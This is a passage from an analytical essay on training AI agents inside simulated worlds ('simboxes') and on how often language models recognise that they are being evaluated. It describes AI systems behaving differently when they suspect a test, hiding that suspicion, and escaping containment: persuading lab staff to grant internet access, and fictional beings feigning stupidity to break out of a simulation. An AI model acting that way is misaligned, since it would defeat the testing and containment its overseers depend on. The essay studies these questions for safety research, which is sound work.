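Soares argues that operators would have to tamper with the AI's mind and falsify the results of its checks to keep up the deception. The AI could make this difficult by using the computing power it supposedly has to find the prime factors of a very large number, then relying on those factors in many later thoughts and actions, so that a false answer would cause errors throughout them. He thinks anyone who understood a mind well enough to falsify all of these results could use the same understanding to build an AI that didn't need deceiving.

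*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats most of these clues. It adds that an AI might still suspect that more advanced beings are simulating our universe, but would have no particular reason to think those beings would care how it treats us.

Much of this doesn't apply to Cannell's plan. He wants a simbox to produce a good architecture, which developers would then train again outside, so he doesn't need a released agent to keep believing in the simulation. Several of Soares's clues also depend on comparing reality with earlier and smaller worlds, and an agent that has known only one world can't make that comparison.

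Cannell says his agents won't have the ideas they would need to use the clues that would work from inside. They will lack even words like "computation" and "simulation", and their senses will suit the physics they grew up with. He suggests that an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would to accept one with four dimensions of space. When a critic predicted that a model would talk someone in the lab into giving it internet access, he replied, much as he had in 2010, that an agent that doesn't know what a lab is can hardly try.

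An agent can only be suspicious of the water if it knows roughly how much computation simulating water takes. A wizard's apprentice wouldn't know this, but an ML researcher might. The researcher would also know that people can train minds inside simulated worlds, because that is part of the field. So Cannell's answer to Soares seems good for the agents he has in mind but weak for the agents in Millidge's objection.

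The isolation also does more to prevent escape than to keep agents from suspecting a test. Cannell mentions that Plato arrived at something vaguely like the simulation idea, and that some Gnostics, members of early religious movements, believed in an ancient equivalent. They had no way to act on the idea, so it posed no risk of escape. But an agent can suspect that its life is a test without knowing what a computer is, as Cannell's worries about religion show.

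Cannell and Soares also have different levels of intelligence in mind. In a footnote, Cannell concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime. He thinks this would take about as much computing as a whole civilisation does, which the operators would notice, and that it is irrelevant to the human-level systems he expects to come first. The two men hardly disagree about whether a superintelligence could make this inference, though how much an agent could infer from so little is a separate question.

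### How often language models recognise tests

Developers trained the most capable AI systems of 2026 on huge collections of human text rather than in simulated worlds, and that text includes a good deal about how people test AI. Cannell anticipated this in 2022 and said that if such systems reached human-level intelligence before the simulation approach did, "we may be in trouble". Researchers have since measured how often these models recognise a test, which gives some idea of how well tests can show a model's honest behaviour when it has not been kept ignorant of the real world.

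Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of AI conversations and tasks from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The standard score for such a task is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions rather than only answering.

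In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. They used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and chose the questions that worked best for each model, up to five. One question was whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. A transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model classed it as a test.

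The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice spontaneously, because the models learn from the question what to look for. This interpretation assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has yet tested.

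Models don't always say when they suspect a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this suspicion inside six openly available models. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference as a direction in the model's activity and tested whether it could separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. At its best layer, every model scored above 0.7. The conversations and test questions also differ in subject and style, which may explain part of the result.

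Heidari and colleagues then collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from the honesty test, and had another model look for signs that the answering model knew about the test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, they generally talked more about being tested.

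Anthropic has reported similar gaps in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model and its tests:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested improved on its predecessor's. But Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of the model's internal activity found it privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, according to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*.
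- For Claude Opus 4.8, the model mentioned tests more often than other recent models did, though a second measure pointed the other way, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic trusted the first.
- For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized" in the card reproduced in *claude fable 5*.
- For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had.

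These rates come from different tests, so they can't be read as a trend. But they show that a low rate of stated suspicion is weak evidence that a model believes its situation is real.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. Several groups have also changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing their internal signals of test awareness. A model may behave better than it otherwise would because it thinks someone is judging it, as Cannell fears, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned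 being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

### Realism instead of ignorance

A laboratory can't easily remove such a model's knowledge of what an evaluation is, so a valid test has to look like ordinary work. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed building tests from real conversations. They remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one, so nearly everything the model sees comes from real use.

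Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by OpenAI's or Google's models. Even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in scores. They recommend comparing a model's tests with real conversations from the same model family.

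Developers can also interfere with the model directly by suppressing internal signals that it is in a test. This is a modest version of what Soares said such a deception would require, and it works only on the signals that researchers have found.

A realistic test is the opposite of a simbox. Cannell's agent has never heard of evaluations, so its world can differ from ours as long as it is consistent, but a stray modern detail may reveal that the world is simulated. A model trained on the internet knows what real work looks like, so any unrealistic detail may reveal that it is being tested. Greater realism makes that model's results more trustworthy, but it doesn't help containment, since the model already knows about people and computers.

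An ML research simbox could be built similarly, as a close copy of a real laboratory with real chips and papers, whose agents believed they were doing an ordinary job. Their discoveries would transfer to the real world, and the test could stay valid if the copy were good enough, though an AUROC of 0.89 suggests that today's copies often aren't. But the operators would have to contain the agents with locked-down networks and hardware, because they could no longer rely on the agents' ignorance. Premise 4 therefore holds for this design if the isolation was meant to contain the agents, but not if it was meant only to keep the test valid.

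## What an ML discovery must share with our world

According to premise 1, an ML insight that agents find in a simulation works in our world only if the two worlds share the features the insight depends on. These may include the mathematics of learning, the hardware that does the computing, the statistics of the data, and the existing methods the insight is supposed to improve. A simulated world has the same mathematics as ours whether or not its designers want it to. The designers have to copy the other features on purpose, and whatever they copy gives the agents evidence about our world.

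### The mathematics of learning

Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, is about as close to pure mathematics as ML gets. A program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection a little. Agents could discover this method in a simulation that had only arithmetic and some pattern to learn, so the simulation would reveal nothing about us.

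*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a computer can discover backpropagation from simple mathematical operations. Each learning algorithm was a short program with three parts, which set up a memory, made a prediction, and learned from the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations that students typically meet by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number, but no derivatives or concepts specific to ML.

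The search began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle the computer picked a few at random (usually ten), copied the best one, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. One processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

One experiment used an automated search for programs that could learn to imitate "teacher" networks. Each teacher was filled with random numbers and turned eight random inputs into an answer, so none of the data came from our world's images, language or physics. When the search used a single teacher, the winning program contained that teacher's numbers. With a hundred teachers, storing the numbers no longer worked, and the search arrived at a two-layer neural network that learns by backpropagation.

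Real and colleagues helped the search in this experiment by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program to match the known solution. Designers who don't already know the solution can't narrow the search this way. The teachers were also neural networks, so a neural network was bound to be a good answer. Even for fitting a linear formula, with similar help, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method.

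Real and colleagues then removed most of this help. They allowed far more operations and programs of any length, and the task was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled images. The best program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network that people had designed and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. It also beat the network on three other image collections, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. It used several techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training.

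To save time, Real and colleagues ran the search only on scrambled versions of the photographs. They multiplied each photograph by a random matrix, which reduced its 3,072 numbers to at most 256. The winning algorithm still worked on full images. Before that test, they kept the form that the search had found but retuned all the constants for the new task.

Simbox operators could treat an agent's discovery in the same way, and the discovery would then need to share less with our world than premise 1 suggests. The retuning isn't always easy, though. Some programs calculated an important setting from quantities that happened to give a good value on the search tasks but not elsewhere, so people had to find and rewrite those lines by hand.

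Real and colleagues also acknowledge that their choices limited what the search could find. Their programs looked at one example at a time, so the search could not find batch normalisation, a common technique that adjusts a network's signals using many examples at once. The programs also had no loops, so the search would have had to build a deep network one layer at a time.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any learning algorithm that works in every world. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on unseen examples if every possible problem counts equally.

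Suppose a forest has four kinds of mushroom, each either safe or poisonous, and an agent has learned about three of them. Of the 16 possible forests, two fit what the agent knows, one where the fourth kind is safe and one where it is poisonous. Any rule the agent uses to guess will be right in one of these forests and wrong in the other. If all 16 forests are equally likely, knowing about the first three kinds doesn't help the agent predict the fourth.

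In a world like that, the operators could not predict success outside a simulation from success inside it, or even from success outside it the day before. The theorem therefore gives no special reason to distrust simulations. It implies that every learner has to assume something about the problems it will meet. Premise 1 would follow only if the necessary assumptions were true of our world alone.

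Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a very general preference for simple patterns lets a learner do much better on real problems than Wolpert's theorem suggests. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Of all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a program at least k bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in a million can be compressed by even 21 bits. Wolpert's average is therefore almost entirely over noise that nobody could learn. Real data can be compressed by far more than 21 bits because they are full of regularities, which a learner that prefers simple patterns can find.

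To test how general this preference is, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, reshaped them into pictures, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the true labels better than random labels, even though the pictures contained no meaningful shapes. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones.

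A simbox already has simple patterns because a program generates its world. Apart from any random numbers and outside material fed into it, that world can't be more complex than the program. Agents in a simulated kingdom of wizards could therefore discover the value of simplicity without learning anything about us. But the data that Goldblum and colleagues tested all came from our world or from simple formulas. Two worlds can both be simple and still suit different methods, just as a network that looks for shapes works better on photographs than on a list of prices.

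### Learning rules from games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. People normally write the rule that updates the agent's network based on its experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule that a computer learned using only toy environments. Agents trained with this rule then learned to play Atari video games with some success.

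*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a much larger version. Its rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network, which starts with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. A large population of agents learns from the meta-network, each in its own game. The system measures how well they do, calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents would do better, and repeats the process.

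The agents also make predictions that have no preassigned meaning, and the process gradually determines what is worth predicting. In the finished rule, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards and how varied the agent's future choices would be.

The first finished rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two collections of games that had not been used to discover it. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon adventure) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They report that their rules match or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks. They also found that using more games, and more varied ones, led to better rules, and that a rule could train agents much larger than the ones used to discover it.

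This is the best evidence against premise 1, because a competitive learning algorithm came out of simulated worlds that nobody had designed to resemble ours. But the tests were also games, so they don't show that the rule would train a robot or a language model. People made those games for other people to enjoy, and an agent trained in them might learn something about what people like to chase, shoot and collect. No agent discovered anything, because the agents only played the games while the search for a better rule happened outside them.

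The rule may also be limited by the worlds it came from. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 on tasks in which the agent's partners were also learning, and found that it behaved differently from a standard method for groups. The researchers tried nine combinations of two settings in 432 runs, but the selected settings changed Disco103's scores on two tasks by only 0.001 and 0.016, which could be chance. They concluded that the difference is intrinsic to the rule. Nine combinations can't rule out every other remedy, but a simbox whose agents do research alone might produce rules with a similar weakness.

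*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaces human games with random ones, which an agent could play indefinitely without finding anything from our world. Each game is a neural network with random weights. The agent sees 32 numbers and a clock, chooses one of four actions, and gets 32 new numbers. Half its reward depends on whether its action matches a hidden random strategy, and the other half on how another random network scores the result. After 128 steps the game starts again.

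Gaspard kept sixteen games in which a standard algorithm had learned to beat simple repetitive play, and used them to train a rule by the same method as Disco103. The trained rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. The table shows average scores on those six after four million steps, where higher is better. DQN is a well-known algorithm written by people.

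| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

So some of what the rule learned from the random games also worked outside them, but not enough to make it competitive. The results were also erratic. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. All these results come from a single training run.

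The gap between this rule and Disco103 doesn't show that a good rule needs human games. Gaspard had about 225 million steps of experience, and notes that even Disco57 took some 34 billion, about 150 times as many. Gaspard also suspects that the random games contain too few problems that need long-term planning. In Acrobot, for instance, an agent has to swing back and forth to build momentum before reaching its goal. Designers could add problems like that to a simulated world without revealing anything about ours, because the need to plan ahead isn't unique to our world.

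### The computing hardware

Attention, the central operation in a transformer, lets every word in a passage use information from the others. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that a computer calculates these connections by multiplying large matrices, which graphics processors do very well. According to *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025), transformers belong to a family of designs called graph neural networks and connect every item to every other. Other graph neural networks take orders of magnitude longer to train on current chips.

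Agents could discover that attention is worth using only if their world had computers that multiply large matrices quickly but fetch scattered data slowly. The operators could arrange this without simulating a chip in detail, by running the agents' calculations on real processors and reporting invented times and prices. The agents would learn some ratios of speeds, which are harmless except for what they suggest about security flaws. But their world would also need powerful computers, and Cannell's filter is supposed to keep out that kind of knowledge.

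In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) writes that an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the components of deep neural networks decades before anyone could make the networks work well. Ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Graphics processors, which were made for video games, were much better at it, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same problem with two cores and four graphics processors.

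Hooker's history supports premise 1 as a claim about usefulness. Backpropagation was just as correct in 1989 as in 2012, but far less useful. Agents with computers like those of 1989 might discover it, try it on a large problem, and sensibly give it up.

The same history also suggests a use for a simulation with unfamiliar hardware. Hooker worries that researchers neglect good ideas that run badly on the chips they have. One example is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects from different angles, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. Agents with different chips might develop ideas that our researchers have passed over. To run those ideas, the operators might need a new chip, which Hooker estimated would cost $30 million to $80 million and take two to three years to develop. That might be worthwhile,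 but only for a very large improvement.

The choice of chip seems to affect a network's cost much more than what the network learns. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same language model on two makes of AI chip and got average test scores within 0.01 of a percentage point of each other. Both chips were built for AI, so the comparison didn't cover radically different hardware. Still, it suggests that agents could find out whether a method works without knowing about our chips, and the operators could then check whether it is affordable.

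### The statistics of the data

Some findings depend only on how much data there is. When Real and colleagues gave their programs 80 images instead of 800, eight of 30 searches added random noise inside the network, which helps stop it from memorising its examples. With 800 images, none of 30 did. When they cut training from 100 passes through the data to ten, all 30 searches made the network change by smaller and smaller steps as it learned. Only three of 30 did so with the longer training. For a simbox to produce these findings, its designers would have to match two numbers, the amount of data and the time available.

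Research on language models requires a test world to share much more with ours. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on English text and graded them on twelve English tests. One test covers how people act and feel in everyday social situations, and another covers false beliefs that many people hold. Agents who repeated the study would have to read a great deal about human psychology, which is one of the sensitive subjects a simbox is meant to hide.

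Zhao and colleagues found that measuring only how well a model predicts the next word can mislead, which is a problem if the designers leave out the other tests. One change to the attention mechanism raised prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 percentage points. Another raised the error by 3% and lowered the score by six points. An agent that saw only the prediction error might have recommended either change if it saved enough computing. Measuring that error on English also still requires English text.

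A network receives words only as numbers. The designers could therefore replace each word in our text with an arbitrary code number before giving it to agents, and many findings should come out the same. It is far less clear how much a capable agent could work out about us from the patterns in those numbers.

Agents could also study the writing of their own world, but their findings would transfer to ours only to the extent that the two worlds' languages are statistically similar. If language models helped to write that world's books, as Cannell expects, the languages would probably be very similar, but the books would also contain much of what those models had learned about people.

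### The methods to improve on

A useful discovery has to improve on what people already have. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of how this can go wrong. A neural network starts with random weights, and the researchers found that smaller starting weights led to better language models. The gain in prediction error was about 0.05 for a model with 0.1 billion parameters but only 0.003 for one with 1.5 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.)

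The researchers traced the loss to two other design features. One was layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. It includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, and this constant outweighs the signals when they are very small. The other was the model's tendency to concentrate its attention on the first word, which small starting weights made worse. When the researchers removed both obstacles, the gain returned.

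If agents whose networks had neither feature discovered that small starting weights help, they would be right, but operators who tried it on a large model like ours would see almost no benefit. The agents would have needed access to our design to find the repair as well.

Zhao and colleagues looked at this kind of failure more broadly. They compared 19 published changes to the transformer with the same unmodified model at 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the data, computing and training settings the same throughout. Six changes beat the unmodified model by more than its usual variation between runs. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two still did. One of those then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, raised the average test score at the smaller size by 0.9 percentage points.

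People had developed all 19 changes in our world, with our chips and text. If so few of them held up in another laboratory, findings from a simulated kingdom might hold up even less often. But Zhao and colleagues didn't adjust the training settings to suit each change, so some may have failed only because they needed different settings. The nine changes that did train at the larger size also kept the direction of their effect, although the order among the better ones changed. All of these were small alterations to a mature design, so the result is weaker evidence about how well a new basic idea would transfer.

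A great idea can also look ordinary in a small experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Agents with only small computers would therefore underrate the transformer. By contrast, Adam, a popular training procedure, seemed to have the same advantage at every size over the simpler procedure it often replaces, so agents could discover that advantage in small experiments.

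Findings that depend on model size also need real computation, because nobody can fake the result of training a large model without already knowing it. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training each 1.2-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on eight chips.

Our existing machine-learning methods would spoil the test more than anything else designers might copy. A transformer's code is short and contains little about humans, but an agent that studied it might begin to wonder how its own mind came about.

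### Faster processors in a universe with other physics

In December 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied on LessWrong to a commenter called Noosphere89, who had claimed that keeping an AI boxed, or isolated, need not reduce its performance. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine two teams, one with an AI that understands people, their language, their technology and their economy, and the other with an AI that understands none of these. The second AI would plainly be unable to do many tasks that the first could.

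Byrnes described three opinions about the ignorant AI: that it is useless, that it could still do something important enough to change the world, or that its only use is to test ideas about alignment. He mostly thought it was useless, with some sympathy for using it as a test. He was very sceptical that it could change the world. He wrote that software that helps to prove theorems is "neat", but he didn't expect it to change much, and he knew of no solution to alignment that needed only a proof of some conjecture. He ended by asking what people would do with the boxed AI.

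Noosphere89 replied that developers could safely let the AI learn about human technology, much as an AI can become arbitrarily good at the board game Go without becoming dangerous. Developers might even be able to teach it about the economy safely, but Noosphere89 considered politics and social life too risky. The AI could then do valuable technical work while people tested its alignment.

Byrnes compared this with a stricter proposal by David Dalrymple, in which an AI would receive only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different makers. He pointed out that much of human technology would fail that condition. The chemical industry would look different if atoms behaved differently, and so would the clothing industry if people lived underwater.

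Byrnes's main example was designing a faster computer processor. An AI would need to know in great detail how present factories make chips, what other tools are available, and how compilers (the programs that translate code for a processor) work. It would need a description in English of what makes a processor good, and preferably a conversation with people about the trade-offs. A really capable AI could also design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. He thought that "a few extremely narrow slices at best" of this work, such as certain optimisation problems, could become tasks that would be exactly the same under different laws of physics.

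Noosphere89 granted that this might be a big concern, but still thought it was worth testing how much a boxed AI could do.

Byrnes's argument does little harm to Cannell's plan, which is to use an ignorant AI for tests. It counts against anyone who also wants inventions from the AI, but it applies less to ML inventions, because much of Byrnes's list concerns land, suppliers and factories, which an ML researcher can do without. An ML experiment happens entirely inside a computer, so the designers can give the agents the complete setting, as they could with a game of Go. Of the items on the list, the agents would still need the tools, the code and a statement of what people want. An agent that knew our processors and compilers in detail would be well prepared to look for ways to break into them.

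### Mathematics or chip design?

The search for basic learning rules is a lot like mathematics. A search using only random numbers found backpropagation, and one using random games found a crude but real rule for reinforcement learning. Improving a particular language model on particular chips is more like designing a processor, because the answer depends on hundreds of choices people made earlier for their own reasons. So Premise 1 is false for some important discoveries but probably true for most of the small improvements that fill the research literature.

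However, operators need only some discoveries to transfer, as long as they can tell which ones do without using much compute. At the size Zhao and colleagues used, testing one idea takes 128 chip-hours, so ten machines with eight chips each could test a hundred ideas in about a week. If only two of the hundred worked, the agents' research might still have been worthwhile. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because people who know our world choose which ideas to keep. The method's weakness is that an idea can pass a test at 1.2 billion parameters and fail at 3 billion, and tests at the largest sizes take far too much compute to run a hundred times.

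None of this shows that an agent ignorant of our world could do the research. The AI systems that did ML research in 2026 were language models, which had learned about the field from human writing. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes such agents as good at varying and combining known methods. A paper generated entirely by AI has passed peer review at a workshop attached to a leading conference. But when the best agents worked on the same open problems as human experts, they improved early and then stalled. Newer agents may get further, but an agent would lose its skill at combining known methods if its designers kept those methods from it.

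Even the experiment with random games relied on human text in this way, since Gaspard used generative AI tools to help write the software and run the experiments. The learning rule came from worlds that contained almost nothing from ours, but setting up those worlds, choosing the games and judging the results drew on what people had already written about ML. A researcher in a simbox would have to do that work without this writing, unless the designers included some of it.

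## How much an agent can infer from a little information

Premise 2 is that an agent able to make an ML discovery can learn the features of our world that the discovery depends on. Premise 3 is that those features reveal sensitive facts. Both depend on how well the agent can reason from what it sees. Given a realistic chip and dataset, one agent might learn only how to use them, while a cleverer one might infer a lot about the people who made them.

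### Yudkowsky's alien message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, argued in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that a very intelligent observer could learn far more from a small amount of data than most people expect. In the story, humanity lives inside a simulation.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars begin to change. Each second, one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people read the sequence as a message of one bit per second. They notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the message almost repeats itself after 512 groups, so they arrange it as a grid. The stars stop changing after a month and a half, having sent 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is about the size of one small photograph.

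The world's scientists have ten years to study the grid before the next one arrives. Neighbouring cells are more alike along the rows than down the columns, which an ordinary flat picture wouldn't explain. One theory is that the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space. Another is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to simple rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expect.

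The grids are frames of a film sent by not very intelligent aliens, whose computer seems to be running our universe. Thousands of years later, the film shows the aliens moving objects and making signs, apparently to teach us the word "rock". People work out the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access and start building machines in the outer world. All this happens within half a billion Earth years of the first lesson, which is three days for the aliens, so each of their seconds lasts about 1,900 of our years.

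Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence looking through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He means that it would be seriously considering the theory alongside Newton's, not that it would already believe it.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce, and his account of it agrees with the data-processing inequality. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed form. A bit reveals nothing about a quantity that is uncorrelated with it across all the worlds the observer thinks possible. Reaching the limit would take infinite computing power, because an observer would have to simulate every possible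 universe with simple laws and keep those that produce the data. Yudkowsky would bet that no mind will ever come close to the limit, though not at extreme odds.

The people in the story succeed because their author decided that they would, and he gave them advantages that an agent in a simbox might lack. The stars flicker in step with the Earth, so everyone can see that something outside is responsible, whereas simbox designers would try to avoid such signs. The people already have computers, cryptography and the idea of a simulated universe. They also receive a film of the outer world, in which its makers eventually appear. From the early grids they learn some physics but nothing about anyone's mind. They learn the aliens' psychology only after the aliens appear and try to talk to them.

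They also have a lot of time to think. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, as Cannell estimates, a million researchers perform about 3 × 10³⁰ in the ten years between two grids. That is about 300,000 times as many as he thinks raising one agent would take.

### Cannell's village

Cannell thinks a lack of knowledge would limit a real agent long before a lack of intelligence did. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he writes that the capability of an agent with limited computing power is "completely constrained by its training data". He therefore expects a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE to become a Plato at best.

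Simbox developers would deliberately limit the information in the data. People in 2022 had the compressed knowledge of 100 billion human lifetimes, and Cannell would not share it with an untested AI. He writes that even Plato was "billions of lifetimes away from any serious containment risk".

He concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of our world. His example is one that has only ever played Atari games, which could know humanity only through vague simulations of entire multiverses, most of them full of aliens. Yudkowsky's ideal observer is similar, since it also simulates possible universes and compares them with the data. The two men therefore agree on how such an inference would work, but disagree about whether any agent worth worrying about would have enough computing power to make it.

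Cannell's argument is good for a simulated village but less reassuring for a simulated research laboratory. If data determine what an agent can do, an agent that has studied mathematics, computers and ML will be far more capable than Plato. Research would probably also need many agents working for a long time, which would bring the simbox closer to Yudkowsky's Earth, though still a long way from it. A thousand agents living for thirty years each would use about 10²⁸ operations, roughly 300 times fewer than the million researchers use on a single grid.

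Some agents can make their own data, so a shortage of data limits their skill less strictly than it limits their knowledge of our world. A program that plays the board game Go against itself can become better than any person without seeing a human game, but it can't find out who invented Go that way.

### Language models in unfamiliar worlds

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could work out the laws of worlds they had never seen. Its 22 small simulated worlds had strange physics, including invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that changed over time. An agent released test particles, received slightly noisy measurements of their paths, and could then revise its ideas and try again. At the end, it submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted how new particles would move. The agent passed only if the program's error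 was below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' paths and another model gave the explanation at least 90% of full marks.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds with one attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. Both did worst when the explanation involved something hidden, such as unseen matter or an extra dimension, which is the kind of thing Yudkowsky's scientists infer from one grid. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model, but its explanations were no better than Claude's. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers. They found that it failed mostly because it hadn't considered the right kind of law. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to think of the right kind of law almost immediately.

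These agents were trained on a great deal of human physics, and their instructions stated that they were in a simulated universe whose laws might differ from ours. An agent in a simbox would have neither advantage. But Wiemann and colleagues used the models' default settings, and stronger models have come out since, so the scores are not an upper limit.

Knowing one world's physics can also make another's harder to understand. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described invented worlds in everyday language and asked three leading models to find the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases. Six of 15 runs passed in a world where force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration, and none passed in a more elaborate one called Decay World. In Decay World, the models almost always predicted correctly whether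 a quantity would rise or fall, but they often used our world's physics to calculate the size of the change. When Zhang asked the models to review their own work, they said they had made no earlier error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. An agent raised in a simbox might make the reverse mistake and imagine that our world follows the laws of its own.

Language models trained only on old text are a rough counterpart to Cannell's village. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. Descriptions of events became harder for the models to predict from around the date their training text ended, as expected if they hadn't foreseen those events. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained first on general text and then on astronomy that put the Earth at the centre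 of the universe. It sometimes produced sentences in which the Earth moves, but so did the version not trained on the astronomy, and the researchers did not conclude that it had inferred that the Earth moves. With only 110 million parameters, the model was too small to tell us much about what a more capable one would do.

Other evidence supports Cannell's view. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents do worse on research problems from after the end of their training data than on earlier ones. In *PhysMent* (2026), seven leading models experimented in 105 simulated physical scenes, and none answered more than 67% of the questions correctly. More rounds of experiments didn't reliably help, and some models got worse. So the systems of mid-2026 were far from the efficiency that Yudkowsky imagines. But solving half of a set of invented universes in five attempts is already more than Cannell's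 farmer could do.

### Dalrymple's condition on inputs

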